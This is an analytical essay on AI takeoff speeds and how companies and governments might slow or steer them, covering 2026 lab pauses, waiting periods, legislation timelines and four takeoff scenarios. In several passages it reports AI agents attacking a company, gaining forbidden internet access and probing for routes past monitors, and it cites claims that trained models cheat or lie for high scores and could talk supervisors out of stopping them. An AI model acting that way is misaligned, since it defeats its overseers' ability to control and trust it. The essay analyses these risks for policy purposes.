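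Investors could withhold money, but most of them profit from fast progress. OpenAI says its stricter security has "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, so its new shareholders may soon be asked to pay for any further caution.

Legal permission may be the strongest lever, since a legislature can bind every company in its territory at once. Amodei has proposed that the American government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI. Neither proposal was law at the end of November.

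In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Laws can also be weak once they pass. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company would find hard to game.

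Genewein and colleagues warn that national rules may push AI development to countries with weaker oversight. They also describe a selection process in which states that adopt powerful technologies survive and expand while states that resist them lose influence, whatever the effect on human welfare. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about regulation both within and between countries, though less so within them. It also notes that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before, when they had the political will.

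### Agreeing to slow down

Genewein and colleagues count deliberate slowdown as another possible bottleneck. In their account, a serious accident changes what the public will tolerate, which makes stricter rules possible. Further scaling eventually becomes politically or commercially unworkable, even though it is still technically possible. Economic and military competition discourage such a slowdown.

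*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes how developers could stop together when one of them finds a dangerous model. It cites a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2026 two laboratories did pause, though each decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters. It also suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Anthropic announced a pause of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.

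Two essays and an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for something more lasting. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

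| Action in 2026 | What it changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Stricter isolation of agents and wider monitoring | Two weeks, with the largest planned training run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Stopped riskier training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Fixed newly found flaws and barred internet access | 11 days |
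| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Called for international pacing but bound nobody | No fixed term |
| Amodei's September essay | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promised access for embedded evaluators | No end date |
| Amodei's November essay | Announced a wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve AI, and a delay to training its next one | 14 days for each model; at least six weeks for the delay |

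The pauses are the best evidence that people can still act, because the companies lose money and research time when they pause. In OpenAI's September pause, people decided to stop, and AI agents then tried to break out of the restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. That division of labour could still work if AI became far more capable than people. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out that they could have escaped by a harder route, or by one the monitors would have detected.

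But the pauses were very short. If AI time horizons double every 131 days, a two-week delay leaves them only about 7 per cent shorter than they would otherwise be. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research, and a single year would take 26 pauses as long as OpenAI's first. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment in the models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, but that researchers can now learn what goes wrong by studying today's models.

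Anthropic's waiting period could matter more than the pauses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the delay over time. Amodei's proposed law might require 60 to 90 days. If building each generation of AI takes *b* days and the wait is *d* days, a full cycle takes:

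*b* + *d*

At present the shorter wait would have little effect. If a new generation takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8 per cent and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 50 per cent. If AI cut the building time to 14 days, the shorter wait would double the cycle and the longer one would make it more than seven times as long. However fast the AI became, a company could complete at most 26 cycles a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. A fixed wait therefore has the most effect when AI builds new generations fastest, and people can enforce it without understanding the AI.

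A company could weaken the limit by improving a model in many small steps and denying that any step produced a new model. Each generation might also bring a bigger improvement than the last. The wait is useful only if people can learn something during it. In 14 eight-hour days, one person could read 1.68 million words, about a quarter of the messages in the July example.

The embedded evaluators, who have started work at Anthropic, are supposed to tell outsiders whether a company keeps such promises. thezvi says that the laboratories let evaluators in but don't give them an employee's full access, in order to protect intellectual property. This fits METR's experience at Anthropic, which let METR's researchers see a lot and then removed much of the evidence from what they published.

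Agreement is harder to reach beyond the companies. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said companies could still hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow recursive self-improvement if the company uses the model in its own research.

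Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments did agree on a hotline for AI incidents. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation, which might slow China too because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

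Some of the disagreement is about what would happen without a slowdown. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* says that most people who signed the letter want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and fear only much faster progress. If so, the two sides agree more about how fast AI should advance than about how fast it would advance if nobody intervened.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi replies that this objection applies to a one-sided pause, and asks Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. The request is fair because Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even to a universal pause.

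### Influence that fades

People with the power to steer a takeoff can still be talked out of using it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

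The experiments show that expertise in arguing offers little protection against a system that argues better. But a safety engineer's position differs from a donor's, and the experiments don't show that AI systems try to talk their supervisors out of stopping them. A supervisor is most vulnerable to persuasion when the AI under review also explains its own conduct. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on the side that wants to continue, but a persuasive enough system might meet that burden with a false explanation. Staff would be safer if they relied on evidence that the AI under review couldn't write or edit.

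*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower danger that doesn't require any AI to deceive anyone. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and at least some public consent. If AI can do most of what people do, these institutions can neglect people with less harm to themselves. Each decision to replace people with AI may make sense on its own, and people may keep their votes and board seats while their decisions matter less and less.

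This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured the effect at the scale Kulveit and colleagues fear. Property and voting rights could preserve people's influence after their work has lost its value, as they do for many pensioners now. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and so have a reason to defend them. If hardly anybody's work were needed, there would be no such group to defend people who don't work.

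People's ability to steer AI development can depend on companies needing their work, as one of Amodei's examples shows. In his November essay, he says he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Researchers can influence laboratories this way only while the laboratories compete to hire them. If AI did the research, companies would have much less reason to care which employer a researcher preferred.

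## Which takeoff scenarios are safer

Writers on AI safety have long argued about which kind of takeoff to hope for, because much of people's influence over AI depends on timing. For example, a researcher's choice of employer will matter for as long as AI companies need researchers, which could be two more years or twenty. These writers mostly use "safer" to mean less likely to end with people permanently losing control, either to AI systems or to a small group that commands them. Most of the dispute is about four scenarios.

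| Scenario | What would make it safer | What could go wrong | Factual claim it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff led by AI alone | Developers know how to control a superintelligence before it begins | Nobody has time to notice and correct a mistake | AI can do all AI research without waiting for people, chips or experiments |
| Slow takeoff in which mixed teams stay useful | Governments and laboratories learn from early failures | Races last longer, and more people can misuse AI | Research goes on needing people for years |
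| Human enhancement first, while AI is halted | More intelligent people work out how to build AI safely | The ban leaks or collapses before they finish | Large enhancement is possible, and a ban can last that long |
| Takeoff distributed across many firms and agents | Rivals and auditors contain one another's failures | Agents collude, or fail together | No system gets far ahead, and the systems have different flaws |

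One scenario can turn into another. A slow takeoff may speed up near the end, and a halt may give way to any of the other three scenarios. A slow takeoff looks like the safest scenario people might achieve, though its advantage is smaller than its supporters tend to assume.

### A fast takeoff led by AI alone

In September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, they wrote in a personal capacity.

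GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes their reasoning. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI. If AI could do that research, a company could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and years of progress might then take months or less. *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. If that year's worth took two weeks, a company board that met every three months would have six and a half years of progress to catch up on at each meeting.

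Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors see three kinds of risk. Society might not adapt in time to new biological weapons, cyberattacks and job losses. People might lose control of AI because hardly anybody would be overseeing the research. A modest lead might also become decisive, which would free whoever held it from the usual checks on power. They add that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict, so fear of a fast takeoff might start a war even if the takeoff never happens.

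They don't claim that an explosion is certain, since it might not happen if computing runs short, some tasks resist automation, research brings diminishing returns or training runs take too long. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* reports that they call their evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. They argue for acting now because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. That is a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden even if an explosion is unlikely, and making companies report how much of their research AI does is a fairly light burden. They also suggest a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, which would be far more burdensome and needs stronger evidence.

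*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It points to a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, and to the importance of the *generation time*, the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop.

Suppose, for example, that each generation of AI takes three months to build. The first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times, the third eight times and the fourth sixteen times. After a year, capability has grown by a factor of:

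2 × 4 × 8 × 16 = 1,024

If each AI generation takes three months and multiplies capability by a larger factor than the one before, capability grows faster than exponentially, yet it is finite on every date. That would be little comfort to a government with one year to respond. But as long as each generation still takes three months, people can regularly stop and check what they have built.

A fast takeoff could be safe if developers had already solved the *control problem*, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence is safe and beneficial. Speed might then even be an advantage, because criminals would have less time to misuse half-capable systems and rivals would have less time to join a race. But the developers would have to be confident in a solution they had never tried on a superintelligence, and would have hardly any time to correct it.

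In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) hoped that developers would be able to prove theorems about how a system would behave as it became more intelligent. He preferred AI designed from mathematical first principles, because its programmers would have to understand it. He thought brute computational force was undesirable because it could succeed without that understanding. Today's models are much closer to the brute-force approach, since developers train them with enormous amounts of computing and can't fully explain the result.

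Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, thinks the results already look bad. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents his November lectures, in which he argued that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Nobody can calculate this probability, and other experts would give very different estimates. But the argument for a fast takeoff works only if the control problem is already solved, and hardly anyone at the leading laboratories says it is.

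### Forty months and ten doublings

Laws take a long time to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, about 40 months later. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, then over the same period it doubles:

40 ÷ 4 = 10 times, and 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024

An AI that could do a one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, when the law was proposed would be able to do a 1,024-hour task by the time the law entered into force. That is about half a year of full-time work, such as running a project.

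Progress was slower than this while the Act was going through. METR's average for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months per doubling, which gives nearly six doublings, or about fiftyfold growth. Even at that pace, ChatGPT appeared about halfway through the process, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's proposal didn't contain.

Faster legislation would help unless AI sped up by more. A parliament that halved the time it takes to pass a law to 20 months would still have to allow for five doublings, or 32-fold growth. If AI's doubling time then fell from four months to one, the parliament would have to pass the law within five months to face no more growth than that.

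The calculation understates how well laws would hold up if they don't depend on what AI can do when legislators write them. A rule that every new model must pass an independent test before its developer uses it would apply equally well after ten doublings, as long as the testers could keep up. The example therefore supports passing general rules early and letting a regulator fill in the details more than it supports giving up on legislation.

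MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the same point about decisions that take days in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They imagine that history ran ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy had 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

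The speed of a takeoff matters because people don't think, talk or learn faster when technology does. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect AI advisers to help a good deal, but the people taking the advice and their institutions would still be slow. Some agreements also have to come before the takeoff. Companies and countries are much more likely to promise to share power while each still thinks another might win.

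### The case for a slow takeoff

The best-known definition of a slow takeoff, from Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the usual rate, so even this slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

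He expected it because many people are trying to build AI that does valuable work. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful system, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, and that one will already have transformed the economy. This also gave him an answer to the argument from apes, in which a modest change to the brain had enormous consequences. Evolution wasn't selecting apes for skill with technology, so it could easily have missed a simple improvement that engineers, who are trying to make AI useful, would be less likely to miss.

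In such a world, superintelligence would arrive after years in which everybody had seen AI do strange and disruptive things. Developers would learn something about the next generation from each failure, while the current one was still weak enough to stop. As a small example, the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its work and isolate its agents more strictly. If teams of humans and AIs remain useful throughout, people can also see the research as it happens and refuse to continue it or blow the whistle, which nobody could do in a laboratory without human researchers.

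These advantages depend on people using the extra time. Five more years would not help much if companies spent them building larger models while governments argued about whether the danger was real. In the bottleneck models, gains also stay modest as long as a few tasks need people, and may jump when none do. A government that had watched AI improve steadily for a decade might therefore have good reason to expect another decade like it, and be wrong.

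Christiano is much less confident than he was. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He was impressed by AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and by the finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If superintelligence arrived that soon, there would hardly be time for a four-year doubling of the economy first, unless economic growth lagged far behind progress in the laboratories.

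Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project's team now expects an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, had previously put his median at around 2030. thezvi, who wrote the report, thinks 2027 is possible but less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting. But thezvi also says many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because METR's report on Anthropic mostly confirmed what the labs had been saying.

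These forecasts may be wrong, but they change the argument. In 2018 a slow takeoff was a prediction about what would happen anyway. Now even Christiano treats it as something people would have to bring about, so its supporters have to explain who would slow AI down and what would be given up to do it.

### What slowness costs

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes between risks that grow with the time people spend in a dangerous condition and risks that come from a single step. A slow takeoff adds to the first kind in the hope of reducing the second. Suppose that half-capable AI brings a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse each year. Over a one-year takeoff this adds up to 1 per cent, and over ten years to:

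1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6 per cent

If a fast takeoff also has a 30 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, its total risk is about 31 per cent. The ten-year takeoff is safer only if the extra time reduces the chance of losing control to less than about 23 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a slower takeoff is safer only if the extra time reduces the risk of losing control by more than it adds in risk from early AI. The choice is easy for anyone who thinks that early AI is harmless, or that nine more years of research would nearly solve the control problem.

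Misuse also becomes cheaper. If the computing needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system that needs a billion dollars of computing today will need about four million dollars' worth in five years. Even if the most advanced laboratories made little progress in that time, thousands of organizations could afford a system that only a few can afford now. Longer races also attract more competitors, and each has a reason to skip the tests that its rivals skip.

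Christiano also worries that theft would make it risky to slow down. Suppose a laboratory builds a dangerous system and responsibly delays using it. If a foreign government steals the system during the delay, the laboratory now has an equally advanced rival that may be less careful, and it can no longer safely wait. thezvi agrees, and thinks a system that runs in commercial data centres around the world is probably impossible to protect from a determined state, while there is at least some chance of protecting one that never leaves the laboratory.

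Christiano concludes that companies should slow down now, while the systems are less dangerous, and use the time to improve their security and risk management so that they can stop later, when it matters most. This seems right, because a pause at the last moment, though the most useful kind if it works, is also the most dangerous if somebody steals the system.

Even a slow takeoff may not prevent one project from winning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a soft takeoff could still give one group a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate everybody else. This depends on how long the leader's lead is compared with the speed of change. If technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a one-year lead equals ten years of ordinary progress, about the difference between the air forces of 1935 and 1945. The leader may also keep its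 discoveries secret while learning from everyone else's.

A takeoff could work this way even if it lasted a decade, so years of warning don't guarantee that power will stay divided. Kokotajlo's argument is weaker if ideas leak quickly or followers can buy what the leader sells. Thefts make it harder to slow down safely, but by the same argument they also make it harder for one company to dominate.

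Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, write that nobody should take slowing AI lightly, because AI could bring cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. They recommend that the United States prepare the means to slow automated AI research without yet deciding to use them. With good preparation, they think AI might even advance faster and spread more widely than it does today while its risks stay manageable. That may be optimistic, but preparing to slow AI sacrifices much less than slowing it, and a government that waits for certainty before preparing may be unable to slow it at all.

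### Bostrom's case for more competent people

People might make better use of any given amount of time if they were more intelligent. Bostrom called enhancing human intelligence perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He thought it would bring machine superintelligence sooner, because more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science. Even if the transition came somewhat earlier, having more competent people build and oversee the new machines seemed "on balance beneficial" to him. He did not think enhancement would let people "keep up with the machines", because the limits of computing hardware are so far above those of a brain.

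The word "somewhat" matters because Bostrom was willing to trade a little time for a lot of competence, but he didn't say how much time would be too much. He proposed genetic engineering, and also "institutional innovations" to improve collective intelligence and wisdom.

A participant in *SRG 4* objected that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas, so more intelligence may not reduce the risk. Suppose that at today's pace researchers would build superintelligence in 20 years and learn to control it in 25. If enhancement doubles the speed of both kinds of research, they will build it in 10 years and learn to control it in 12.5, which is still too late. They will learn to control it first only if enhancement speeds up control research more than 1.25 times as much as it speeds up AI research.

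The condition is stricter if part of the safety work can't go any faster. Suppose 4 of the 25 years are for passing laws and setting up institutions, and the other 21 are for control research. If enhancement doubles the speed of AI research, people have 10 years in total. Laws and institutions still take 4 of them, which leaves 6 for control research, so it must go 3.5 times as fast.

So the objection shows that intelligence isn't automatically good for safety, but Bostrom's claim can still hold if intelligence helps control research more than capability research. *Superintelligence* gives a reason to expect this. Developers can make AI more capable by trial and error, but they may not get another chance if they fail to control a superintelligence. Control therefore needs foresight, which should benefit more from intelligence than trial and error does.

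This is plausible, and it fits Anthropic's description of AI progress as mostly scaling things up and fixing what breaks. However, enhanced people would choose their own careers, and AI companies offer extremely high pay and interesting work. If nine in ten of them joined the race to build AI, the tenth's unusual skill at controlling AI might not matter.

The institutional half of Bostrom's proposal passes this test more easily. A government that pools its experts' judgments better, or a laboratory that listens to staff who object, gets better at overseeing AI without getting equally better at building it. Institutional improvements also don't have to wait for children to grow up, and the genetic gains that might arrive in time are only a few IQ points. If a more competent generation oversees the transition, it will probably consist of people now alive who have found better ways to work together.

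### Halting AI while people become more intelligent

Another answer to the objection is to ban the dangerous work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) call for an international ban on building superintelligence. They suggest using the time to make some people much more intelligent, so that those people might work out how to build AI safely. They argue that alignment has to work on the first serious attempt, and that today's researchers are too ready to believe in plans that would fail.

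Their proposed ban would prohibit anyone from owning more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and would make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has written about both sides of this. He supports human enhancement and argues that the hardest part of alignment is a shortage of deep new ideas, which come disproportionately from exceptional minds. More intelligent people might also understand the danger better and agree more easily on what to do. If society had another route to a much better future, it would have less reason to take risks with AI.

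He also takes the arguments against enhancement seriously. AI research strongly appeals to very intelligent people, so making more of them might bring dangerous AI sooner. Enhancement could also give its first users an unfair advantage and create conflicts that make international agreement harder. A halt would reduce the first worry but might worsen the second, because countries would be competing over enhancement while they were supposed to be cooperating on AI.

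The halt would have to last for decades. If the first children of iterated embryo selection were born in 2037, an optimistic date, they could begin research in 2059, 32 years after a halt that began in 2027. They would then need time to solve a problem that nobody has solved.

Meanwhile, better methods would keep reducing the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system. Suppose it takes 100,000 of the 2024 chips at first. To bring that down to the permitted eight, algorithms have to become 12,500 times as efficient. At a threefold improvement each year, they would do so in less than nine years. For the limit to last 32 years, the annual improvement *g* must satisfy:

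*g*<sup>32</sup> < 12,500, so *g* < 1.34

The ban would therefore have to slow progress in algorithms from the present 200 per cent a year to below about 34 per cent. A ban on large data centres alone would fail, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well. Inspectors can find a data centre by its power supply, but it is much harder to find three people working on a better algorithm. Any of the enhanced people who broke the ban might do so more effectively than anyone before them.

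Countries would also need a way to check that others were keeping to the ban. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI, say that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist. They consider a treaty hopeless because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and expect the two presidents to negotiate directly after a disaster that kills a great many people. An agreement that leaders reach in a panic could stop AI quickly, but their successors might not keep it for three decades.

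The halt also has to end well. If it stops people training new models but lets them keep making chips, whoever restarts AI research will have far more computing power than anyone had before, and the takeoff could be faster than it would have been without a halt.

Of all the proposals, this one takes the danger of AI most seriously and gives human intelligence the largest role. But nearly all the difficulty is in the halt. Governments that could enforce such a ban for 32 years would have given ordinary people that long to do safety research, and would have solved one of the hardest coordination problems anyone has attempted. Enhanced people might then be very useful, but the plan would have overcome its largest obstacle without them.

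### Many firms and many agents

In the remaining scenario, no single project is in charge. Evans and colleagues' proposal for AI systems that check one another is a plan for this kind of takeoff. They think the idea of one giant mind "leads to policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no group can use them to seize power.

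Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt (2012) proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They wanted developers to connect AI closely to the "Global Brain", meaning people and the computers and networks that link them. They hoped that an AI that had always worked through human networks would absorb human values and have less reason to treat people as outsiders. They also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to be fairly slow, with people closely involved.

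Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, they thought it better to build advanced AI sooner rather than later, because an AI that starts to improve itself can't get very far very quickly while computers and other technologies are still limited. This argument gets weaker every year, as companies build more of the data centres that a fast takeoff would need, but it is still a fair reason to worry that a badly designed halt might make a later takeoff faster.

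Developers have since unintentionally carried out much of the experiment that Goertzel and Pitt proposed. They train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, hundreds of millions of people talk to the models, and agents use the same internet as everyone else. Being connected to people gives an AI more chances to learn from them and also more ways to harm them. The models have learned a great deal about human values, but in July a group of agents used an internet connection to attack a company.

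Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, focus on the second possibility in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that general intelligence may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents with different skills in which no single agent is generally intelligent. A laboratory could test every agent, find each one harmless, and miss what the agents can do together. If the agents belonged to different companies, perhaps nobody would be responsible for testing them together.

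Large numbers of agents can also fail in ways no designer intended. Something similar happened in May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by several per cent within minutes, before most of the loss was recovered. The programs were following their instructions, but they were reacting to one another. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade and cooperate in controlled markets that are partly sealed off from the human economy, with records of what each agent has done and *circuit breakers* that stop activity when something goes wrong.

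Goertzel and Pitt wanted to bring AI closer to human networks, while Tomašev and colleagues want a barrier between the two. The case for a barrier now has better evidence, because agents exist and have caused incidents. The barrier can still let in human supervisors, who can watch and correct the agents inside a controlled market while the market limits what the agents can do outside it.

Whether a distributed takeoff is safer than a concentrated one depends mainly on whether the other systems can contain one that fails. Suppose that ten companies each have a powerful AI and each AI has a 5 per cent chance of turning against people. If one rogue system is enough for a catastrophe, and the ten are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is:

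1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40 per cent

That is eight times the risk from a single company. If the other nine can always stop a rogue system, a catastrophe requires all ten to fail, and the chance of that is practically zero. But if all ten share one flaw, perhaps because their developers used the same training method, they fail together and the risk is still 5 per cent.

This makes it hard to recommend distribution in general. It protects people well against a company that wants to seize power, because rivals have strong reason to resist. It protects them less well against an engineered virus, which a single system could help release and the well-behaved systems might not be able to contain. Competition also makes each company more likely to rush.

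A circuit breaker has a similar weakness if every company must decide separately to use it. A company that stops its agents loses business to those that keep theirs running, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Stock exchanges avoid this by halting trading for everyone at once when prices fall past a fixed limit. To do the same in a distributed takeoff, somebody would need the authority to halt AI agents in many countries, and nobody has that authority yet.
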